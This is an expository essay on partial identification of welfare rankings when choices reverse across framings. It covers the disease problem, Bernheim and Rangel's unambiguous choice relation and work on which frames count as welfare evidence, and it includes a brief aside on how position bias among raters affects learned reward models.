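# Partial identification of reward functions from choices that contradict each other across framings

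## Contradictory choices, frames and what data can identify

Economists usually infer what a person wants from what the person chooses, a method called revealed preference. If someone picks tea when coffee is also on offer, the economist concludes that tea is better for that person, and with enough such choices can rank everything on the menu. But people sometimes choose differently because the same options come in a different order or in different words, and then no single ranking explains all their choices. Economists can still learn from such data through partial identification, which means working out which rankings the choices leave possible and reasoning with that whole set.

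### The disease problem

In the best-known case, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked university students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent took the certain option. A second group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent took the certain option.

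Neither answer is a mistake on its own, since a cautious person can prefer 200 certain survivors to a gamble with the same average, and a bolder person the gamble. But 200 survivors out of 600 is 400 deaths out of 600, so whoever takes the certain programme in one version ought to take it in the other. Each version went to a different group, so nobody in the experiment contradicted themselves. Still, if the groups were otherwise alike, a gap of 50 percentage points implies that at least half of these people would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

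The result has been replicated, though with a smaller effect. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, ran the problem in 36 samples with 6,271 participants. They found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations (Cohen's d), compared with 1.13 in the original study. The effect was statistically significant in 86 percent of the samples, and it hardly differed between the United States and other countries or between the laboratory and the web. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, reports that meta-analyses also show the effect changing in size across variations of the task without disappearing.

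At least one study clearly failed to replicate the effect. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) gave a COVID version to 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 and found a gap of about 5 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Gaines had changed some of the wording, but also compared the result with 11 other estimates from the same year. Most of those were at least as large as the estimate from Klein and colleagues, though none was as large as the original. The 5-point result looks like an outlier, and nobody has a good explanation for it.

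Another worry is that the two versions may not describe the same options. "200 people will be saved" leaves 400 people unmentioned, and a reader might take it to mean that *at least* 200 will be saved. The same reader might take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. For that reader, the certain programme is better in the first version than in the second, so switching makes sense. Most earlier studies that spelled out both halves of every option found that the effect disappeared. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, ran a larger test with 1,697 American adults and found that some of the effect remained, which suggests that incomplete wording explains only part of the reversal.

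LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave 292 Princeton undergraduates both the lives-saved and deaths versions of the problem, about 50 minutes apart. Seventy-two percent chose the same programme both times. Three quarters of the others, about 21 percent of all the students, switched in the direction that Tversky and Kahneman would predict. The first answers alone show a larger effect. Among students who saw the lives-saved version first, 25 percent took the gamble, compared with 57 percent of those who saw the deaths version first. This 32-point gap is larger than the 28 percent who switched in either direction. Probably some students recognised the problem the second time and stuck to their earlier answer. LeBoeuf and Shafir found that students who enjoy effortful thinking were more consistent across the two versions, but their first answers depended just as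 much on which version they saw. Two matching answers from one person can therefore make the presentation seem to matter less to that person than it does.

### Frames, rewards and the assumption that links them

A *frame* is a feature of how a choice is presented, such as the default or the order of the options, that can change what someone chooses but that the analyst assumes does not change how good the options are. This assumption is a judgment the analyst has to bring to the data. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give the example of a person who picks hot chocolate over ice cream once and ice cream over hot chocolate another time. If the first choice was in winter and the second in summer, the weather changed which one was better, so the season is not a frame. If the only difference was which item came first on the menu, the reversal is puzzling.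 The dispute over "at least 200" is likewise about whether the wording of the disease problem is purely a frame or also tells the reader something about the options.

Suppose an analyst watches a person choose from different menus under one fixed frame. If the choices are consistent, they reveal a ranking of the options, called the *displayed ranking* for that frame. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, take a collection of such rankings from one person as their data.

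But the analyst wants to know the *welfare ranking*, which orders the options by how good they are for the person. A *reward function* r, which economists call a utility function, represents this ranking by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Choices among a few options that carry no risk can reveal the order of these numbers but very little about their size. A person with r(a) = 3, r(b) = 2 and r(c) = 1 makes the same choices as a person with r(a) = 100, r(b) = 2 and r(c) = 1, although losing a would be much worse for the second.

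The analyst can't observe r directly, so inferring it from the displayed rankings requires a *linking assumption* about how a person's reward function relates to the choices observed in each frame. The classical assumption is that the person picks the available option with the highest reward in every frame. The *identified set* contains all the reward functions that would still fit the data under the linking assumption even if the analyst had unlimited data of the same kind. An analyst can also define the set over rankings, or over the possible shares of a population that prefer one option to another.

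### What more data cannot fix

Assuming for now that there are no ties, three options a, b and c have six possible welfare rankings. An analyst who makes the classical assumption and sees a person always choose a over b can rule out the three rankings with b above a. The remaining three differ in where they put c. This is *partial identification*, in which the data narrow the possibilities but leave more than one. If the analyst also sees the person choose b over c, only one ranking is left, and the data *point-identify* it. (They still don't point-identify the reward function, because many reward functions represent the same ranking.) If the person only ever faces single-item menus, the data rule out none of the six rankings and identification fails completely.

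The set can also be empty. If the choices were recorded correctly, an empty set means the linking assumption is false. This differs from failed identification, in which the data are uninformative and every ranking remains in the set.

Partial identification differs from sampling error because collecting more of the same data does not remove it. In the first group of the disease problem, 72 percent of 152 people took the certain option, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. A hundred times as many respondents would shrink that margin to less than a point. But if each of them read only one version, we still would not know which of them would have switched on reading the other. Similarly, watching someone choose a over b another thousand times provides no information about c. Goldin and Reck separate the two problems by first assuming that the analyst knows the population averages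 exactly, and they deal with statistical uncertainty on its own.

When there are infinitely many options, unlimited data can settle a comparison that no finite amount of data can. This problem doesn't arise with three options. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) describe a person who chooses among the numbers from 0 to 1 and always prefers the larger. Suppose an experimenter offers this person pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1. If the experimenter could see the choice from every such pair, and assumed that preferences are continuous (close numbers are treated similarly), they could conclude that 1 is at least as good as 0. But after any finite number of pairs, some continuous preference still fits every choice and ranks 0 strictly above 1.

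### One person, two frames

Now let the same person choose among a, b and c in two frames. When a is shown first, the person takes a, and takes b if a has run out. When b is shown first, the person takes b, and takes a if b has run out. Each frame gives a perfectly orderly displayed ranking:

| Frame | Displayed ranking | What the classical assumption requires |
|---|---|---|
| a shown first | a over b over c | r(a) > r(b) > r(c) |
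| b shown first | b over a over c | r(b) > r(a) > r(c) |

The first row needs r(a) to be larger than r(b), and the second needs it to be smaller. No reward function satisfies both, so the identified set is empty. The same happens whenever a person's choice from the same options changes with the frame. Rubinstein and Salant point out that the classical assumption fits a set of displayed rankings only when the rankings are all identical. Goldin and Reck make the point for a population. If people are assigned to frames at random and the average choice differs between frames, then some people would choose differently in the two frames. For each of those people, the classical assumption implies that the best option differs between the frames, but by definition a frame doesn't change which option is best.

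One possible repair is to allow ties, so that choosing a over b shows only that a is *at least as good* as b. Chambers and colleagues call this weak rationalization, and the stricter reading strong rationalization. The two frames then require r(a) ≥ r(b) ≥ r(c) and r(b) ≥ r(a) ≥ r(c), which both hold only when r(a) = r(b) ≥ r(c).

The person might be indifferent between a and b and take whichever comes first. The two displayed rankings can't rule that out, but the repaired assumption permits no other explanation. Option a could be much better for the person, with seeing b first pulling them away from it, or the reverse could be true. These are about the most natural explanations, and the analyst has excluded both with no evidence beyond the contradiction itself. If a is in fact much better, an analyst who believes r(a) = r(b) will readily give the person b instead, thinking the swap does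 no harm.

Real indifference can be tested, because if two options are equally good, a small improvement to one should decide the choice in every frame. Tversky and Kahneman ran an experiment that comes close to this test. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent took the sure gain and the risky loss. Added up, that combination gives a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite combination gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

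It is far more likely that most people failed to do the addition than that they rate the two combinations as exactly equal. An analyst who allows ties would have to say that they do rate them as equal, and so do not care about a certain extra $10.

Ties also cause a more general problem. A reward function that gives every option the same number fits any choices, since no option is ever worse than another. Chambers and colleagues show that without further restrictions, an experimenter who allows ties may infer that a subject is indifferent among all the alternatives, whatever the subject's real preference. Experiments often make this problem worse by giving people no way to say that they are indifferent. Kühberger notes that the original disease problem and most of the studies that followed it did not offer that answer.

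### Weakening the link

If both displayed rankings are accurate and the order is only a frame, the classical assumption has to go. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel keep only the comparisons that choices never contradict, which here puts a and b above c and leaves a and b unranked. An analyst with good reason to distrust a frame can discard the choices made in it. Goldin and Reck trust the choices of people who would choose the same option in every frame and put bounds on what the whole population prefers, an approach that owes much to the econometrician Charles Manski. Rubinstein and Salant model the distortion. They specify which rankings a person with a given welfare ranking might display, then work backwards from the displayed rankings to the possible welfare rankings. Others look for the single ranking that comes closest to all the choices and treat the choices that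 don't fit it as mistakes.

Machine learning researchers meet the same problem when they try to teach a system what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm looks for reward functions under which someone's recorded behaviour, such as driving a car, would be optimal or nearly so. These functions make up the *feasible reward set*. In learning from human comparisons, a common way of training chatbots, people pick the better of two outputs and developers fit a reward function that gives higher scores to the outputs people picked. Both methods depend on a linking assumption, and if raters tend to favour whichever answer appears first on the screen, no single reward for the answers explains every pick. A model that treats the disagreement as random noise can then score two answers as roughly equal when one is much better, the same error as the false tie between a and b.

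## The unambiguous choice relation and the rewards it allows

The person who takes a when a comes first, and b when b comes first, never takes c while either is available. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) base their method of judging welfare on facts like this, which hold in every frame.

Bernheim and Rangel define welfare in terms of choice itself, whereas other economists often treat inconsistent choices as distorted evidence of what a person truly wants. Bernheim and Rangel take no position on whether the person has a true reward function, so deriving an identified set of rewards from their unambiguous choice relation requires an extra assumption.

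### Menus, frames and two relations

A choice situation (X, d) consists of a menu X of available options and a frame d, which Bernheim and Rangel call an ancillary condition. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose from X in frame d. This set usually contains one option, but it can contain several if the person would take any of them.

To separate frames from features of the options, Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that a planner decides on the person's behalf. A car's colour is a feature of the option because it stays the same whoever decides, so a planner who must give someone a red or a green car can sensibly ask which one that person would pick. The moment at which the person chooses belongs in the frame, d, because its meaning changes when somebody else is choosing. Bernheim (2008) explains in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that, by this test, hunger while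 choosing a meal is a frame and hunger while eating it is part of the option. Other analysts may draw the line elsewhere without changing how the rest of the framework works.

The analyst then decides which situations to admit as evidence, a collection Bernheim and Rangel call the welfare-relevant domain, G. It is hard to say what could justify leaving a situation out, and for now we take G as given. Bernheim and Rangel assume only that every finite menu appears in G in at least one frame, and that the person chooses something in every situation in G. They do not assume that the choices are consistent in any way.

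Two relations follow:

- **x P\* y** (the unambiguous choice relation) holds if the person never chooses y in any admitted situation where x is also available.
- **x R′ y** holds if, in every admitted situation with both available, the person is willing to choose y only when also willing to choose x.

P\* corresponds to "better than" and R′ to "no worse than". If there is always exactly one option the person would choose, the two relations coincide for any pair of different options. x P\* y does not require the person to choose x whenever it is available, since they may prefer some third option to both. When choices are consistent and framing makes no difference, P\* is the ordinary revealed preference relation.

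### Why P\* has no cycles

P\* can't put a above b, b above c and c above a, however erratic the person's choices are, and the proof is short. A welfare relation with such a cycle would be useless for choosing among the three.

Suppose P\* had a cycle, with x₁ P\* x₂, x₂ P\* x₃ and so on until xₙ P\* x₁. The menu of these n options is finite, so it appears in G in some frame, and the person chooses something from it. But each option on the menu has another one above it in P\*, so the person never chooses it there, which is a contradiction.

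Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 1 is a little stronger. It rules out any cycle of R′ links in which even one link is also a P\* link. Suppose x₁ P\* x₂, and the person chooses from a menu of all the options in the cycle. They do not choose x₂. Since x₂ R′ x₃, they would choose x₃ only if they were also willing to choose x₂, so they don't choose x₃ either. The same step eliminates each remaining option and finally x₁, leaving nothing to choose, which is a contradiction. A planner who swaps one option for another whenever R′ holds, and counts a swap as a gain when P\* holds, can therefore never return to the starting option after recording a gain.

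The proof depends on the big menu being in the data. Suppose the person takes a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}, and the data include no other menus. Then a P\* b, b P\* c and c P\* a, which is a cycle. Adding a choice from {a, b, c} breaks the cycle whichever option the person takes. If they take a, for instance, they have chosen a with c available, so c P\* a no longer holds.

Real data sets rarely contain every menu. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, computed P\* from ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone, and found cycles for 19 percent of them. They had to amend the definition of P\*, because the original wording ranks x and y each above the other if a shopper bought neither when both were affordable. Their version ranks x above y only if the person also chose x at least once when y was available. Bernheim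 and Rangel instead suggest predicting the missing choices with a model of behaviour, so their approach depends on the model's accuracy.

### The strongest relation that respects every admitted choice

An option is improvable on a menu under a given relation if the relation ranks another option on that menu above it. Under P\*, no option the person chooses in an admitted situation is improvable on the menu they chose it from. This follows directly from the definition of P\*, but it is a weak property by itself, because a relation that ranks nothing also has it.

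Theorem 2 singles out P\* as the relation that ranks the most pairs without making any admitted choice improvable. If a relation Q puts x above y where P\* does not, then the person chose y in some admitted situation where x was available, and Q makes that choice improvable. Any relation that avoids this can therefore contain only comparisons that P\* already contains. Bernheim points out that a weaker relation would omit some comparison on which the choices never conflict.

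This is a strongly liberal standard. No government can improve on a choice in G, because the framework never counts such a choice as a mistake. Anyone who thinks people make mistakes in some kind of situation has to argue at the start for excluding that situation from G.

An option can also be unimprovable on a menu from which the person never takes it. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, whatever that flavour is, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Buying nothing might be best, since the shopper does that when they see the full range. Strawberry might also be best, since they take it over everything else when the decision is easier, and P\* rules out neither option.

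### Unanimity across frames

P\* takes a simpler form under the assumptions of Theorem 3, which are that every menu appears in every frame and that within each frame d the person chooses whatever maximises some utility function u_d. Then x P\* y holds exactly when u_d(x) > u_d(y) in every frame.

If x has higher utility than y in every frame, the person never chooses y when x is available, so x P\* y. Conversely, if x P\* y, the person never chooses y from the two-item menu {x, y} in any frame, so x must have higher utility in every frame. Economists call this the multi-self Pareto criterion. It treats the person in each frame as a separate individual and counts a change as an improvement only if all of these individuals would gain.

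In the running example, both displayed rankings put a and b above c, so a P\* c and b P\* c, but P\* does not rank a and b against each other.

Bernheim and Rangel apply the same theorem to anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. In one version of their model, a person with y dollars and an amount z of some good has utility y + d·v(z), where the anchor moves d between a low and a high value. Suppose one unit of the good adds 10 to v, and d ranges from 1 to 2. The person will pay up to $10 after the lowest anchor and up to $20 after the highest. Buying at $8 is unambiguously better than not buying, and buying at $25 is unambiguously worse. At $15, whether the person buys depends on the anchor, so P\* does not rank buying against not buying.

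Bernheim warns against reading P\* as a vote among several inner selves. Two psychological theories can attribute quite different inner preferences to a person and still predict the same choices, in which case P\* is the same under both.

### From comparisons to rewards

To link P\* to reward functions, the analyst needs an assumption, and the natural one is that x P\* y implies r(x) > r(y). The identified set is then the set of all reward functions r that satisfy this condition for every pair P\* ranks.

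Bernheim and Rangel don't need this assumption, because for them P\* is the welfare standard. An analyst who believes there is a reward function to find needs some reason to think that unambiguous choices reflect it. Bernheim's reason is that if someone consistently chooses A over B, and nobody can get them to switch without misleading, confusing or coercing them, it seems safe to conclude that they are better off with A. He concedes that people can invent counterexamples and that the presumption rests largely on introspection.

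Agreement across frames protects against an error only if some frame removes it, so the most worrying counterexamples are biases that operate in every admitted frame. If a shopper underestimates the sugar in a drink however the shop displays it, P\* may well rank that drink first, and then every reward function in the set will too.

With finitely many options, the identified set is never empty, because an analyst can always construct a reward function that respects P\*. The analyst gives the highest number to the options that have nothing above them in P\*, sets them aside, and repeats this with the remaining options, using a lower number each time. Every round has at least one such option. Otherwise, the analyst could keep moving from each option to one above it and would eventually return to an earlier one, completing a cycle, and P\* has no cycles. If x P\* y, then y cannot be set aside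 while x remains, so x always gets the higher number.

(With infinitely many options this can fail even without cycles. Suppose someone ranks points in a plane by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties. That is a perfectly consistent ranking, but no reward function represents it.)

In the running example, the procedure assigns 2 to a and b, and 1 to c. This reward function is one member of the set, which also includes every r with r(a) > r(b) > r(c) and every r with r(b) > r(a) > r(c). The set therefore allows three welfare rankings, all with c last: a first, b first, or the two tied. Under the classical assumption with ties allowed, only the tied ranking was possible.

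*The transitive core* (Nishimura, 2018) similarly suggests reading an incomplete ranking as the set of complete rankings that the person might truly have. This reading loses no information as long as the incomplete ranking is transitive, meaning that whenever x is above y and y is above z, x is also above z. P\* has no cycles, but it isn't always transitive.

### A choice that the rewards overrule

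In Bernheim and Rangel's Example 1, the person described earlier, who takes a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}, also takes a from {a, b, c}. The example has no frames, and all the inconsistency comes from the menus.

| Pair | Choices made with both available | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | a from {a, b}; a from {a, b, c} | a P\* b |
| b and c | b from {b, c}; a from {a, b, c} | b P\* c |
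| a and c | c from {a, c}; a from {a, b, c} | none |

The person has chosen each of a and c when the other was available, so P\* leaves them unranked, even though it ranks a over b and b over c. Any reward function that respects P\* has r(a) > r(b) and r(b) > r(c), so it also has r(a) > r(c). Every reward function in the identified set therefore ranks a over b over c, and under that ranking the person was wrong to take c from {a, c}.

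So going from P\* to rewards has overruled a choice, which Bernheim and Rangel designed P\* to avoid. This was inevitable because, by Theorem 2, P\* already ranks as many pairs as a relation can without overruling a choice. Adding a comparison between a and c therefore had to overrule one.

The inference that a is better than c is legitimate if being better for someone has to be transitive, as most economists and philosophers think. The ranking a over b over c also fits the choices best, since it contradicts only one of the four while every other strict ranking contradicts at least two. But the evidence is thin. Only the choice from {b, c} favors b over c, because the person takes neither of them from the larger menu. If that choice was the mistake, the argument that a is better than c fails.

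Nishimura's transitive core is more cautious. It uses only choices from pairs, and ranks x above y only if every option that matches or beats x also matches or beats y, and x matches or beats every option that y matches or beats. In this example the three pairwise choices form a cycle, so no pair meets these conditions, all three options stay unranked, and every reward function remains possible. This avoids relying on a single shaky choice, but it discards the fact that the person never took b when a was available.

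None of this affects the person with two orderly frames. Under the conditions of Theorem 3, P\* is transitive because each frame's utility function ranks options transitively. Each u_d also respects P\*, so it belongs to the identified set, and every choice the person makes is best under at least one reward function in the set. Moving to rewards can overrule a choice only if choices within a single frame are inconsistent or some menus are missing from some frames.

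### Must the true reward appear in some frame?

The identified set built from P\* can contain rankings that the person never displays. In *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Naik and Reck (2024) exclude such rankings by making a stronger linking assumption. They suppose that the person's choices in one of the frames, the normative frame, reveal what is really good for the person, though the analyst may not know which frame it is. The possible welfare rankings are then just those the person displays in some frame.

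Naik and Reck's assumption makes little difference in the running example, where it keeps the two displayed rankings and rules out the tie between a and b. The difference grows quickly with more options. Suppose there is a fourth option d, and one frame displays a, b, c, d from best to worst while the other displays b, a, d, c. Both frames put a and b above c and d, and P\* contains nothing else. Four strict rankings are consistent with P\*, including a, b, d, c and b, a, c, d, which neither frame displays. With ten such pairs ranked one above another, and the second frame reversing the order within each pair, P\* would allow 1,024 strict rankings and Naik and Reck's assumption would allow two.

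Both approaches settle the same individual comparisons. Naik and Reck use their assumption to justify unanimity, because if x ranks at least as high as y in every frame, it also does so in the normative frame, whichever that is. The narrower set also links comparisons to each other. In the four-option case, an analyst who learned that a is better than b could conclude that c is better than d from the narrower set, but not from the wider one.

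The narrower set makes sense when one frame plausibly removes the bias altogether. If shoppers ignore a sales tax added at the till, their choices when prices already include the tax may well reveal what they want. The narrower set makes much less sense when the frames are different orders of the options. If coming first always helps, one order may favour a and c while the other favours b and d. The person might truly prefer a to b and d to c, and neither order would show both preferences.

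Naik and Reck argue that all work in behavioural welfare economics that uses choices to judge welfare assumes a normative frame, openly or not. That seems too strong, because the wider set also uses choices but requires only that unanimous comparisons be right, even if every frame leads to some mistaken choices. The wider set also works for Example 1, where choices in the only frame fit no ranking, so the narrower assumption has nothing to select.

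Either set can exclude the true reward if people sometimes overlook options. Someone who prefers y to x might never notice y when x is available. P\* would then rank x above y, and recovering the person's true preference would require a model of attention.

### Is P\* too coarse to guide policy?

If the person chooses y over x in even one admitted situation, x P\* y does not hold, even if they choose x over y in thousands of others. Critics therefore complain that P\* will often leave unranked the options a policymaker has to choose between. Naik and Reck, citing work by Jean-Michel Benkert and Nick Netzer, say that P\* is uninformative for a wide range of behavioural policy problems.

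Changing a default is the clearest case. Suppose an employer switches the default pension contribution without changing the available contributions, and a worker moves from one contribution to another. If both defaults are admitted frames, the worker has chosen each contribution with the other available, so P\* can't rank them. The same goes for any policy that changes only the frame. Bernheim and Rangel state that the welfare effect of such a change is always ambiguous, though many people wanted a theory like this mainly to judge defaults.

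Bernheim and Rangel also apply the relation to procrastination. In the standard model, a person gives everything after today an extra discount. The frame is the sequence of steps in which the person decides. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if every such sequence is admitted, a later reward is unambiguously better than an immediate one only if it is still worth more after the extra discount has been applied once for every period of waiting. If the extra discount is 5 percent, a period is a day, and there is no ordinary discounting, a reward 30 days away must be worth about 4.7 times as much as a reward today, and a reward a year away about 135 million times as much.

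Those figures are absurd as a guide to saving for retirement. They arise because G includes sequences in which the person can, day after day, give up a distant reward for a slightly less valuable immediate one. Someone who foresees this may as well take the money now. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the criterion may be useful here only over short horizons. A related oddity is that having more to consume every day need not count as unambiguously better. Bernheim replies that anyone uncomfortable with this is implicitly judging that some of these situations should not count, and should explicitly remove them from G.

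More generally, P\* becomes coarse only when the anomalies are large. Theorem 8 makes this precise for a sequence of choice patterns that get closer and closer to maximising a continuous reward function u. In every admitted situation, whatever the person chooses lies within some distance of a best option, and this distance shrinks to zero along the sequence. Then for any option x and any margin ε > 0, there is a point in the sequence after which every option with reward at least u(x) + ε stands above x in P\*, and every option with reward at most u(x) − ε stands below it. The theorem also needs some technical conditions, chiefly that the set of all options is compact, which for points in ordinary space means closed and bounded.

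The proof relies on u being continuous, which keeps options with clearly higher reward some minimum distance from options with clearly lower reward. Once the person's choices always fall within that distance of the best available option, they never choose a clearly worse option when a clearly better one is available, which is what P\* requires. In the anchoring example, if the anchor moved the person's limit only between $14.90 and $15.10, P\* would settle every price outside that 20-cent range.

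This is reassuring for small errors about quantities and prices, but it doesn't help much with the disease problem. When people choose between a few separate options, the only choice very close to the best option is the best option itself, so the theorem covers only cases with no reversals except between equally good options. A person who switches from the certain programme to the gamble isn't making a small mistake. The theorem doesn't help if the switch is rare either, because it requires choices to be nearly right in every admitted situation, not just in most.

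In Bouacida and Martin's data, P\* leaves less unranked than its critics would expect. Besides the grocery data, they used an experiment in which 102 students chose payment plans from every possible menu within two sets of four plans. Just over half made inconsistent choices. For those students, P\* still ranked 80 percent of the pairs, and menus of two to four plans had an average of 1.32 plans that were not improvable. The grocery shoppers were all inconsistent, yet P\* ranked 99.2 percent of the pairs of bundles they had bought, and an average of 1.31 bundles per menu were not improvable.

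The grocery figure probably overstates how many pairs P\* can rank. A pair counts as ranked if the shopper bought one bundle when the other was affordable and never did the reverse, so some pairs may count as ranked only because the shopper had few chances to reverse the choice. The students faced every menu, so their data are the better test, but neither data set varied the frame on purpose. In an experiment designed to make people reverse a choice between two options, P\* would leave exactly those two options unranked for everyone who reversed.

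## Deciding which frames count as evidence of welfare

Removing a choice situation can add comparisons to P\* but never take one away, because P\* keeps only the comparisons that no admitted choice contradicts. An analyst who wants a clear answer therefore has a motive to remove situations. Bernheim and Rangel agree that some choices should be ignored, but they want a defensible reason for each exclusion. Before excluding any frames, the analyst has to decide what counts as a frame.

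### Frame or feature?

An analyst can remove any contradiction between choices by describing the options more finely. The person in the running example takes *a* from one list and *b* from another. If the analyst treats "*a* from a list that starts with *a*" and "*a* from a list that starts with *b*" as different options, the person never faced the same menu twice, so the choices don't contradict each other.

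John Broome discusses this move using a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences seem to form a cycle. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, which removes the cycle. If we accept every reply of this kind, nobody is ever inconsistent. Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other.

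Bernheim and Rangel point out that if options can be redescribed without limit, so that every detail of a decision is part of the option, each option appears in only one situation, and choices offer almost no guidance about any other situation. Broome's restriction avoids this problem, but it requires the analyst to decide what people can rationally care about before looking at their choices. Economists adopted revealed preference largely to avoid such judgments.

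The delegation test tries to draw the line another way, by treating a feature as part of the option only if it would remain when a planner chose for the person, as a car's colour would. Suppose x and y both arrive on Friday, and a person picks y when deciding on Thursday but x when deciding on Friday. We could redescribe the options to include the chooser and the day, as in "x chosen by this person on Friday". But if a planner chooses, the options become "x chosen by the planner" and "y chosen by the planner", which the person has never chosen between. For the planner to learn anything from the person's choices, the day of the decision has to be treated as a frame.

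The test gives an awkward result for Maurice. If a planner sends him home, he hasn't turned anything down and so isn't being cowardly, which means the test can't count cowardice as part of the option. Yet the cowardice may matter to him. The test identifies what a planner can learn from choices, and this differs from what matters to people whenever they care about having made a choice themselves. The problem is much less of a worry for list order or an arbitrary anchor, which hardly anyone would defend as part of what the person gets.

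### Choices based on a misunderstanding

The least controversial reason to exclude a choice is that the person didn't understand what they were choosing. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, when the traffic is coming from the right, which nobody takes as evidence that they want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude any situation in which the person misunderstands their options, whether through inattention, poor memory, a bad forecast or slow learning. They define a mistake as a choice that was made in one of these situations and contradicts choices the person makes when they do understand their options.

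Bernheim later put this in terms of two kinds of judgment: judgments about what people want and judgments about the means to it. For example, a woman called Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She picks a yellow box over a red one because she misremembers it as containing bananas. It actually contains pears, and the red one contains apples. Her mistake about the boxes doesn't make her judgment about fruit wrong. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has only ever discredited judgments about means.

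Deciding which frames count is difficult because choices alone rarely reveal what someone believed. Bernheim and Rangel suggest provisionally excluding suspect situations, then checking whether the conclusions change when those situations are included again. For young children or people with severe dementia, nearly every situation may be suspect. The analyst then has to use the choices of similar people who can decide soundly, which Bernheim and Rangel accept is paternalism.

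*Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) applied this reasoning to light bulbs. A compact fluorescent bulb saves about $5 a year compared with a traditional incandescent, but in 2010 Americans had put one in only 28 percent of the sockets that could take it. They may have disliked fluorescent bulbs, or not known how much money they could save.

In an online experiment with 1,533 Americans, people chose between the two kinds of bulb at a series of prices. Allcott and Taubinsky then gave a random group information about energy costs and bulb lifetimes, and everyone chose again. At first, people would pay an average of $2.90 more for the fluorescent bulbs. The information raised this premium by an average of $2.30 and increased the fluorescent share at market prices by about 12 percentage points.

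If the informed choices are the right ones, the change in what a person will pay measures that person's earlier mistake. On that assumption, Allcott and Taubinsky calculate that the best subsidy is about $3. A ban on incandescents does worse because many people would still pay substantially more for them after reading the information, and their losses outweigh everyone else's gains. The ban also did worse under most, but not all, of the alternative assumptions they tried. These calculations leave out pollution.

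The calculation assumes that the information corrected everyone who was uninformed or inattentive and had no other effect. Allcott and Taubinsky call this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of the approach. It could fail if some people guess that the experimenter favours fluorescent bulbs and overreact, or if people who give too little weight to a long series of small savings still do so after seeing the total.

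In their second experiment, they randomly gave information to shoppers at a large home-improvement store and found no statistically significant effect on which bulbs people bought. An increase of more than about 5 points is unlikely. Shoppers may already have had the facts from the store, leaving little to correct. Or the busy setting may have kept them from absorbing the information, in which case their choices are no better evidence of welfare than uninformed choices. Sales figures can't show which explanation is right, because information can correct large mistakes in both directions and leave total sales unchanged.

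### Ranking frames by how much they inform

Caplin and Martin (2020), in *Framing, Information, and Welfare*, developed a way to tell which of two frames informs people better without assuming what those people want. The comparison is easy when one option dominates another, meaning it is better whatever happens. In a health plan experiment they cite, plain-language descriptions cut the share of people choosing a dominated plan from 48 percent to 18 percent, so the plain-language frame is clearly better in that case.

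Deciding which frames count is harder when people face a real trade-off. In an invented example, Caplin and Martin compare a cheap plan with an expensive one. The expensive plan is worse value for money but gives better access to doctors about half the time. The table shows the share of people who choose the cheap plan.

| Description of the plans | Same access to doctors | Expensive plan has better access |
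|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 20% |
| Plain language | 90% | 70% |

People respond much more to whether the expensive plan offers better doctor access under the normal description than under plain language. Switching about 3 percent of the cheap choices made under the normal description to expensive, and about 63 percent of the expensive choices to cheap, without looking at doctor access, reproduces the plain-language rates of choosing the cheap plan, 90 and 70 percent. No such switching of the plain-language choices reproduces the normal rates, 80 and 20 percent. The normal description therefore leaves people at least as well off under any preferences that fit the data, although an official who thinks the cheap plan is always best would favour plain language.

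This scrambling test can miss some cases. Caplin and Martin's more general test ranks one frame higher only if people do better in it under every utility function that could explain their choices in both frames. In the health-plan setting, this test ranks the frames for two-thirds of the possible data sets that at least one utility function can explain.

The method assumes that people choose the best option given what they have understood, so a frame changes choices only by changing information. It also requires data on how people choose as the facts vary. In the disease problem, everyone faced the same two programmes, so the data can't show which version's choices track the facts more closely, and the method gives no reason to favour either version.

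### Looking for authority in the pattern of choices

When nobody has clearly misunderstood anything, an analyst might keep the choices that are consistent with each other and ignore the rest as anomalies. Bernheim and Rangel call this the coherence criterion. Its main problem is that any single choice is coherent, so a small enough set of situations always satisfies it. In the running example, each list order produces a coherent ranking, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer either order.

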